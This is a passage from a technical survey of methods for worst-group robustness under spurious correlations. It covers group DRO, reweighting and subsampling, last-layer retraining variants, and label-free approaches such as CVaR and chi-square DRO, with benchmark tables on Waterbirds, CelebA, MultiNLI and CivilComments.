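On the image datasets, regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training and raised it a lot under group DRO. A regularised network cannot fit every example, and ordinary training fits the rare group badly because that raises the average loss least. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the training data was 35.7% with ordinary training and 97.5% with group DRO. With early stopping, average test accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO than with ordinary training, by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. A stronger weight penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

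Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on waterbirds on land was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, against 1.0 point for landbirds on land. Small groups are easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a handicap to each group's loss that depends on its size:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\left\{L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

The developer chooses C on validation data. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the handicap is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land therefore count as the worse of these two groups until their loss is 0.23 lower than that of landbirds on land. In ordinary training, the same terms would only add a constant to the average loss, which would not affect what the model learns.

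The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups improved while the large ones got worse. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

### Can fixed weights do the same job?

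Group DRO ends up giving the rare groups more weight, and so does reweighting, which is simpler. Sagawa and colleagues compared them over the same range of weight penalties and stopping times, with a limited extra search over C for group DRO. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
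| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting achieves most of the gain on the two image datasets but does slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. Weights based on group size don't reflect how hard a group is to learn, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that on MultiNLI these weights overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Better-chosen fixed weights might close the gap. For convex losses Sagawa and colleagues proved that some set of weights always exists for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average. Without convexity this can fail, and they show it with a dataset of only two points. Suppose there are three candidate models, with these losses (the zeros are for simplicity):

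| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Group DRO selects B, but minimizing a weighted loss with fixed weights that add up to 1 never does. If point 1 has at least half the weight, model A's weighted loss is at most 0.5, which is lower than B's 0.6. If point 2 has more than half, the same is true of C. This example could not arise with convex losses, because a model halfway between A and C would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point.

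A deep network may not behave like this example, and the image results suggest that fixed weights often come close. But even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first.

### Simple balancing against group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues put the simple methods through a more demanding comparison. To Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI they added CivilComments, a set of comments from online forums that a classifier has to label as toxic or not. Its attribute is whether the comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Black or Muslim. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran every combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their test results for worst-group accuracy were:

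| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's 1.7-point lead over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and the three methods that use group labels differ by no more than the noise.

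On MultiNLI, group DRO is about eight points ahead of the next best method, and its 78.0% is close to the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues found. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too crude for this dataset. Few of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier has to learn much about meaning anyway. Subsampling removes the link between negation and contradiction, but it also discards 96% of the data, and early-stopped reweighting has a similar effect. Group DRO can put moderate extra weight on the groups that need it and still learn from the rest. This explanation is a conjecture, and it is hard to test with only one such dataset.

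They also balanced the two labels instead of the groups, which requires no group labels in training. Reweighting the labels gave a mean of 76.2%. Subsampling them gave 69.6%, lower than ordinary training, possibly because the random selection can leave out most of a very small group.

All these scores depend on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose settings by average validation accuracy, every method got much worse:

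| Method | Mean with group labels in validation | Mean without them | Fall with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% | 9.4 points |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 61.2% | 12.0 points |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 68.4% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 10.3 points |

Ordinary training with a group-labelled validation set (73.5%) beat group DRO without one (65.6%). A developer who can get only some group labels should therefore use them for the validation data first.

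The last column gives the results without early stopping or a strong weight penalty. Group DRO and reweighting lost ten points or more, as expected from the argument about perfectly fitted data, while subsampling lost almost nothing. Subsampling also kept its accuracy through long training runs, whereas the other methods tended to peak early and then decline.

Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it is fast. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. But the passes are shorter because they cover fewer examples, and a model may need more passes. On Waterbirds, their best subsampled model took about 175 passes over 224 images, while their best group DRO model took six passes over 4,795, so group DRO processed fewer images in total. On CelebA, subsampling processed far fewer images, about 45,000 compared with 2.5 million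 for group DRO.

Surprisingly, training on 224 photographs works as well as training on 4,795. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data use it poorly. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so they did not have to learn to recognise birds from 224 images alone.

All these experiments also had a fairly large number of rare examples for choosing settings. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, like the test set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier on a skewed one. A validation set of the same size with the training proportions would have about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single photograph would change that group's accuracy by seven points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction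 methods with little data, a very strong spurious correlation and a validation set as skewed as the training set. They found that the shortage of rare examples made the choice of settings and models unreliable. The most consistent method in their study fills the rare groups with altered copies of training images, which can work even if a group is empty, whereas group DRO and balancing need real examples from every group.

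### Are equal shares the right target?

Balancing assumes that every group should have the same share of the training loss. That would be right with unlimited data if the goal were to minimize the average loss over equally common groups. With limited data, weighting a few examples heavily makes the model depend on their quirks.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work out the best compromise for a simple linear regression. There are two groups, which differ only in their baseline values a_0 and a_1. Group 1 makes up a share p_tr of the training data and p_te of the test data. The share of the training loss it should have is approximately

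$$p^* = \frac{p_{te} + \eta\,p_{tr}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\,p_{tr}(1-p_{tr})}$$

Here σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of features and n is the number of training examples. The best share lies between the training share and the test share, and η determines how far it is from each. Suppose the group makes up 5% of the training data and half of the test data, with 50 features, a noise variance of 1 and baselines that differ by 1. With 1,000 examples, η is 1.07 and the best share is 27%, so each rare example should have about 5 times its natural weight instead of 10. With 100,000 examples, the best share is 49.5%, so plain balancing is almost right.

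No such formula exists for neural networks, so Holstege and colleagues search for the shares. They hold out part of the data, fit the model's last layer with the current group weights, measure the loss on the held-out part, and adjust the weights to lower it. Then they refit and repeat. They added this search to five existing methods, including group DRO, subsampling and reweighting, on three datasets. The measure each search targeted rose in 12 of the 15 cases at the 10% significance level and in 8 at the 5% level. Only five gains exceeded one point, and the largest was 5.6 points. The gains were largest on Waterbirds, the smallest dataset, as the formula would suggest.

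This version of group DRO adjusts only the group weights to the worst group, and the model minimises an ordinary weighted loss. There are only four or six group weights, so this leaves less room for overfitting than adjusting the whole last layer to the worst group.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, go further and give every example its own weight. They train a network in the ordinary way on about 90% of the training data and then work only on its last layer, using the other 10%. For each of those held-out examples, an influence function estimates how a small increase in its weight would change the loss on a separate, group-labelled target set:

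$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The two gradients show whether a change in the model that helps example i would also help the target set. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse corrects for how easily the model moves in each direction. The method computes these influences for each target group and combines them using exponential group weights like those in group DRO. It then raises the weights of helpful examples, refits the last layer and repeats.

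The method of Qiao and colleagues averages 82.5% worst-group accuracy across the four datasets that Idrissi and colleagues used. Qiao and colleagues list 82.0% for group DRO, 81.5% for refitting the last layer on balanced groups, and 78.4% for reweighting. The half-point lead over group DRO is too small to matter, and on CelebA the new method is 1.9 points behind. Its real advantage is that it needs group labels only for the usual validation set, half of which serves as the target set, whereas group DRO also needs them for all the training data. It also tolerates wrong labels. When Qiao and colleagues mislabelled as many as 40% of the held-out examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the mislabelled rare examples received weights close to zero. Average accuracy drops, as it usually does with such methods. The groups had unequal total weights in their best models, which is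 further evidence against aiming for exact balance.

People collecting training data also have to decide how many examples to take from each group. Pan and colleagues trained models on 343 different mixes of four groups for each of four datasets. Many unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one in adjusted accuracy (the unweighted mean of the group accuracies), and some beat it.

Their theory treats the core and spurious features as bell-shaped clusters and calculates each group's accuracy from the training mix. In the simplest case, with equally common labels and a classifier that gives the spurious feature τ times the weight of the core feature, a group's accuracy is

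$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\frac{m_1 \pm \tau m_2}{\sqrt{2(m_1 + \tau^2 m_2)}}\right)$$

Here m_1 and m_2 measure how clearly each feature separates its two values, and erf is the error function. The sign is plus for groups in which the spurious feature agrees with the label and minus for the others. With both m values at 2 and no reliance on the spurious feature (τ = 0), every group has an accuracy of 92.1%. With τ = 0.1, the two kinds of group have accuracies of 93.9% and 89.7%, so the mean falls by only 0.3 points but the minimum falls by 2.4. A mix with nearly the same adjusted accuracy as a balanced one can therefore have noticeably lower worst-group accuracy.

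Pan and colleagues use the slope of adjusted accuracy to decide which groups should get more examples. They tested this from three starting mixes, chosen because the slope there did not point towards balance, and accuracy rose faster along the slope than towards balance. In one test on a Waterbirds variant, oversampling towards a mix found this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.1%, against 36.6% for oversampling towards balance. Undersampling towards the new mix reached 84.8%. The printed figures for plain undersampling cannot both be right, since the worst-group accuracy (83.7%) is higher than the mean over the groups (77.7%). The method needs an estimate of how separable the features are, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of attributes.

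Changing a group's share of the training data sometimes hardly affects accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it predicted which groups would benefit from more examples.

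A better predictor was how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal features. Alloula and colleagues prove a bound for the case where only the last layer changes. Suppose that, among examples with the same label, the two groups' feature distributions differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event). Then changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it changes overall accuracy. If these distributions are identical, examples from one group are as useful as examples from the other.

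In tests on two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging view or procedure raised mean group accuracy by about three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A hospital could use such a test to decide which images are worth collecting. However, the groups in these experiments differed only in an attribute that was not a misleading clue to the label. On Waterbirds, the background is a misleading clue, and the group proportions matter a great deal.

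### Group labels that miss the spurious feature

Group DRO can only reweight the groups it is given, so those groups have to separate the examples where the spurious feature misleads from those where it helps. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the groups do not separate them. A spurious feature S and a label Y each take the values 0 and 1, and the two training groups are the same size.

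| Group | Share with Y = 1 when S = 0 | Share with Y = 1 when S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |

Breaking the link between S = 1 and Y = 1 requires more training examples with S = 1 and Y = 0, which only group 2 contains. But giving group 2 more weight also brings in more examples with S = 0 and Y = 0, which strengthens the link between those two values. If S is evenly split within each group and group 1 has weight q, the share of examples with Y = 1 is q/2 when S = 0 and 1/2 + q/2 when S = 1. The difference is 50 percentage points for every q, so no mixture of these groups removes the correlation. To remove it, Zhou and colleagues let the weights vary within each group as well as between groups.

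Labels that are merely imprecise do less damage. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment, replacing the label for sex with a closely related one, whether the person was wearing lipstick. They also added four distracting attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

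## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

The earlier layers of a neural network classifier turn an input into a list of numbers, called internal features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them to score each label. Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, keeps the earlier layers of an ordinarily trained network and refits only the last one on group-balanced data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this does about as well as group DRO while using far fewer group labels. The method depends on the network having already learned to represent the core feature, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

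### Refitting step by step

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Run held-out, group-labelled examples through it once and store their internal features. The standard image network produces 2,048 per image.
3. Subsample the held-out groups to the size of the smallest one. On Waterbirds this leaves 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to this balanced set.
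5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights.

With two labels, step 4 is a logistic regression. If B is the balanced set and h_i is the list of features for example i, it finds the weights w and the constant b that solve

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell(w^{\top}h_i+b,\ y_i)+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The last term penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many weights to exactly zero. Without it, 2,048 weights can easily overfit 532 images, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging helps because each draw leaves out most of the images in the larger groups. On CelebA, a single refit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%. The developer only has to choose λ.

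The table compares the results with ordinary training and with group DRO, whose figures come from earlier studies.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, refitted | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
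| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

### Reading the core feature from a network that ignores it

Kirichenko and colleagues first tested Waterbirds networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background reached 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The output scores for a whole image were also roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the last layer adds up two nearly separate contributions, new weights can reduce one and keep the other. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found the same mechanism in a controlled setting, where refitting greatly reduced the weights on units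 carrying the spurious feature relative to those on units carrying the core feature.

These Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned bird features. Two other experiments used small networks trained from scratch. In one, the network sorted handwritten digits into five pairs (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), and each pair had a usual colour in the training data. The test colours were random. When the training data had no link between colour and label, ordinary training reached 94.5% accuracy in the worst group.

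| Training digits in their usual colour | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, ordinary | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst group, refitted | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

One network got every example in its worst group wrong, but it still contained enough information about shape for a new last layer to classify most of them correctly.

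The other experiment used images made of two stacked pictures. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed the object to classify, the core feature, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of training images, refitting came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom half alone. When they always matched, the results were less convincing than they first appear. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network that had trained only on the top digits. It reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. The network trained on both halves did better on 7s and 9s, at 99%, but about the same on clothes and vehicles. A successful refit on clothes or vehicles therefore doesn't show that the network had learned anything specific about the core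 feature.

If standard training learns good enough features, group DRO's advantage should lie mainly in its last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested this by refitting the last layer of both standard and group DRO networks, which then performed similarly.

### What refitting needs

Refitting the last layer takes little compute because the earlier layers run only once per example. Once the features were stored, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a classifier on 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor. The results also depend little on how the original network was trained. A Waterbirds network trained with poorly chosen settings had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and refitting raised it to 88.0%.

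The balanced examples should be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew them from the training data instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. Once a network has fitted a rare training example, its internal features for that example differ from those for new examples of the same kind, so the new last layer learns from unrepresentative data. When they removed the rare groups, such as blond men in CelebA, from the network's training and used them only for refitting, accuracy on CelebA rose to 89.0%.

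The features matter more than the last layer, and much of the success of retraining on Waterbirds depends on ImageNet pretraining. Without pretraining, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%. With features trained only on ImageNet, it reached 88.7%. CelebA, which has over thirty times as many training images, provides better evidence that ordinary training can learn useful features, since retraining the last layer reached 85.0% there without pretraining.

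*Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical condition for failure. A network learns the core feature alongside an easier spurious one because using both lowers the loss further, but this breaks down when the core feature is the noisier of the two. If η_core and η_spu are the noise levels, the error after refitting can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of

$$\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

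With three times as much noise in the core feature, the error could be nine times the optimum. Waterbirds and CelebA may be favourable cases, because a bird's species and a person's hair colour are usually easy to see, while a medical diagnosis often isn't.

A test on ImageNet also shows that retraining the last layer has limits. Standard networks tend to recognise objects by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the network that Kirichenko and colleagues used followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with the original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

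### A test on skin lesions

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used deep feature reweighting to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

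| Group | Ordinary training | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The reported rise in worst-group accuracy, from 64.4% to 85.8%, is for the group that was worst before refitting. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy after refitting is 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

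The accuracies are weak evidence about whether the classifier still relies on patches. Before refitting, the network recognised malignant lesions equally well with and without a pasted patch, so the pasted patches caused few of its errors. Its main problem may have been that 88% of the training images were benign, and refitting on equal numbers would correct for that. Pasted patches may also look different from real ones, and a refitted classifier could use that difference as a new cue.

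Le and colleagues therefore examined the network with activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a score. After refitting, the maps concentrated more on the lesion, but in some images they still highlighted the patch. Individual units fell into three types. Some responded to patches or other irrelevant areas, and refitting gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third type responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and refitting kept some of these. A linear layer can scale such a unit's output but cannot separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch, unless other units happen to cancel the response to the patch.

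This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of selected images. Le and colleagues didn't measure how many mixed units remained or how often those units changed a prediction, and they caution that activation maps may be inaccurate. Kirichenko and colleagues had run a more direct test on ImageNet pictures, replacing the background and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. Refitting raised that share from 87.5% to 92.4%. When object and background came from different classes, refitting lowered the share of predictions that matched the background from 14.8% to 11.2%, so most of the reliance on the background remained in that test.

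Later work has not settled whether retraining the last layer is enough for medical images. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) lists results for CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, on which refitting with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.4%. However, an ordinary network trained for longer on more varied images reached 75.6% without refitting. Neither figure shows which parts of the X-ray the classifier used.

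### Refitting with fewer group labels

Automatic feature reweighting, from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refits the last layer without group labels. It trains a network on 80% of the training data and keeps the other 20% for refitting. A network does worse on new examples from rare groups, so its own mistakes indicate which held-out examples to emphasise. If p̂_i is the probability it gives to the correct label of example i, and n_y is the number of held-out examples with label y, the example's weight is

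$$\mu_i \propto \frac{\exp(-\gamma\,\hat{p}_i)}{n_{y_i}}$$

With γ = 4.4, an example with a probability of 0.1 counts about 50 times as much as one with the same label and a probability of 0.99. The groups in Waterbirds make up between 1.2% and 73% of the training data, but with this weighting each had between 15% and 31% of the total weight. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one, to avoid losing accuracy on the common groups. Refitting takes less than a minute. Qiu and colleagues still used group-labelled validation data to choose γ and the penalty.

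A simpler option is to balance only the labels in the held-out data. LaBonte and colleagues found this a strong baseline, and it seemed to help even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason. They first suspected that the network squeezed each class's training examples together around the majority group, and that refitting the last layer on examples that were not squeezed this way found a better boundary. Their measurements did not support this explanation.

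They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out data. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. Without any balancing, it did not beat ordinary training on any of the four standard datasets. The earlier gains on Waterbirds therefore arose because the held-out images came from the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. On CelebA and CivilComments, the gains arose because the original networks had been trained with a form of label balancing that works badly for whole networks, and refitting corrected the resulting errors. Zhang (2025) draws on the same experiments in a thesis, *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, and concludes that ordinary training with the best choice of label balancing matches refitting.

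Choosing held-out examples well can reduce the labelling needed. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer on examples where the network and an early-stopped version of it disagreed. This method performed nearly as well as deep feature reweighting, but it used no group labels and needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data.

### Other classifiers on frozen features

To and colleagues replace the single linear layer with an ensemble of prototypes. A prototype is a point in the space of internal features, and each member of the ensemble has one for every label. If D is a scaled distance and f(x) is the input's feature vector, a member gives label y the probability

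$$P(y \mid x)=\frac{\exp(-D(f(x),\,p^{(y)}))}{\sum_{k}\exp(-D(f(x),\,p^{(k)}))}$$

The method trains 15 ensemble members one after another, each on a different random balanced subset, and averages their probabilities. A penalty discourages each new prototype from pointing in the same direction as earlier ones for the same label, in the hope that different prototypes will capture different kinds of landbird, including the rare ones. To and colleagues have no theory of why the method works, but in their tests ensembles of linear classifiers did little better than deep feature reweighting, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain.

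Their fairest comparison puts each classifier on the same kind of network. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Classifier | Group labels for refitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | No | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Deep feature reweighting | No | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| Prototypes | No | 91.0% | 81.9% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
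| Deep feature reweighting | Yes | 89.0% | 86.3% | 63.8% | 66.5% |
| Prototypes | Yes | 91.0% | 87.7% | 74.8% | 71.5% |

The prototypes lead throughout, but the methods may not have been tuned equally. Deep feature reweighting scores 63.8% on MultiNLI here and 74.7% in the original study, a difference as large as the prototypes' lead. To and colleagues also describe tuning by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, so the runs reported as not using these labels may still have relied on them.

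Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, keep a linear last layer and change the examples it learns from. Their method starts with the stored features of a few training images, 16 per label on Waterbirds, and finds the validation examples with the highest loss. It fits the last layer to the stored features for several steps, then calculates how to alter those features so that the same fitting would give a lower loss on the hard examples. If H is the set of stored features, θ′(H) is the last layer fitted to them, and η is a step size, each update is

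$$H \leftarrow H-\eta\,\nabla_H L_{\text{hard}}(\theta'(H))$$

The edited features no longer correspond to any real photograph. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues used an image generator to turn the edited features of landbirds on land into pictures, the results looked more like landbirds on water. The procedure took 1.4 minutes on Waterbirds after ordinary training. It uses group labels only to choose settings.

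The next table lists published worst-group accuracies for these methods. Its prototype results come from a network trained for longer, and they are better than those in the table above on every dataset except CivilComments.

| Method | Group labels for refitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
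| Automatic feature reweighting | No | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| Prototypes, better-trained network | No | 94.1% | 84.6% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Prototypes, better-trained network | Yes | 94.1% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| HSFM | No | 93.1% | 89.2% | not given | not given |

The networks in these rows were trained differently, so small gaps between them mean little. HSFM's 0.2-point lead over deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds amounts to about one more correctly classified photograph of a waterbird on land. HSFM's CelebA figure isn't comparable with the others, because Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained on about 48,500 images with nearly equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. Their CelebA figure for deep feature reweighting matches the one from the full, skewed dataset.

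All these methods keep the original assumption that the frozen features are informative enough. Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge that if they are not, the earlier layers may need training too. The results that To and colleagues collected include one method, group-aware priors, applied both to the last layer alone and to the whole network. Training the whole network raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, left it unchanged on CelebA, and raised it from 74.3% to 77.8% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result is about the same as group DRO's and higher than that of any last-layer method in the table.

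## What can be done when nobody has labelled the groups?

The methods described so far mostly rely on group labels, if only in the validation data. Many datasets have none, because nobody recorded the attribute or nobody knows which attribute matters. One response is to train the model to do well on every sufficiently large subset of the data. Another is to guess the groups from a first model's errors or internal features and use the guesses as labels. Both can raise worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks. But in the broadest comparison, leading methods of both kinds did worse than simply balancing the class labels.

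### Protecting every large subset

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. Suppose eight examples have a loss of 0.1, one has 1.0 and one has 2.0. The mean loss is 0.38, but the CVaR for the worst 20% is the mean of the two highest losses, 1.5. A simple way to train on CVaR is to sort each batch by loss and update the model on only the worst fraction.

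CVaR is a form of DRO. Its uncertainty set contains every reweighting of the n examples that gives none of them more than 1/α times its usual weight:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_i q_i=1$$

Averaging the loss over any group with a share of at least α is one of these reweightings, so that group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR. In the example, no two of the ten examples have an average loss above 1.5. A smaller group's average loss can exceed the CVaR, as the single worst example does with a loss of 2.0. To cover the waterbirds on land, α would have to be about 1.2%, so each update would use only one photograph in 86.

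A chi-square ball limits how far the weights as a whole can move from equality, instead of capping each one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(nq_i-1)^2\le r$$

The smallest radius r that includes every group with a share of at least α is 1/α − 1, which is 4 when α is 20%. If no weight reaches zero, the worst expected loss is the mean loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the losses. In the example, this is 0.38 + 2 × 0.603, or 1.59.

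| Loss | Number of examples | Weight of each, ordinary training | Weight of each, CVaR | Weight of each, chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weighted loss | | 0.38 | 1.50 | 1.59 |

Like group DRO, both methods lose their effect once a network fits all its training data.

### Users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) applies this kind of DRO to services that people can abandon. The developer keeps retraining the model on data from current users. A group that the model serves badly loses users, so it supplies less of the next round's data. If N is the number of users in group k, R is the group's loss, ν(R) is the fraction who stay and b is the number who join, then

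$$N_k^{(t+1)}=\nu\!\left(R_k^{(t)}\right)N_k^{(t)}+b_k$$

Suppose two groups each gain 100 users per round, and the service keeps 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. Their numbers settle at 1,000 and 500. The second group now supplies a third of the training data instead of half, so the next model is likely to fit it less well. If the service then keeps only 70% of that group because of the worse fit, the group shrinks to 333 users, a quarter of the total, and later models are likely to fit it even less well.

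DRO limits the loss of every group that makes up more than a chosen share of the population, without the developer needing to know who belongs to which group. If the limit is low enough in each round to keep people from leaving, the group does not shrink. The paper compares this aim with John Rawls's theory of justice, which judges social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. It also warns against relying on DRO for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because such a general method can do little to enforce a particular standard of fairness.

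### Rare examples and wrong labels

A high loss can mean that an example belongs to a neglected group, or that its label is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct label for a photograph of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.2. If someone has mislabelled an ordinary landbird as a waterbird, a good model might give that label a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. CVaR will select the mislabelled photograph first. As the model improves, the loss on the real waterbird falls while the loss on the mislabelled landbird rises.

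In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, a 1% labelling error rate would produce 48 mislabelled photographs, almost as many as the 56 waterbirds on land. With α at 1.2%, these errors could make up most of the training signal. Classical robust statistics discards points with extreme losses, while DRO emphasises them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* acknowledges this conflict and notes that noisy data greatly weaken its upper limit on minority loss. It leaves open whether any algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

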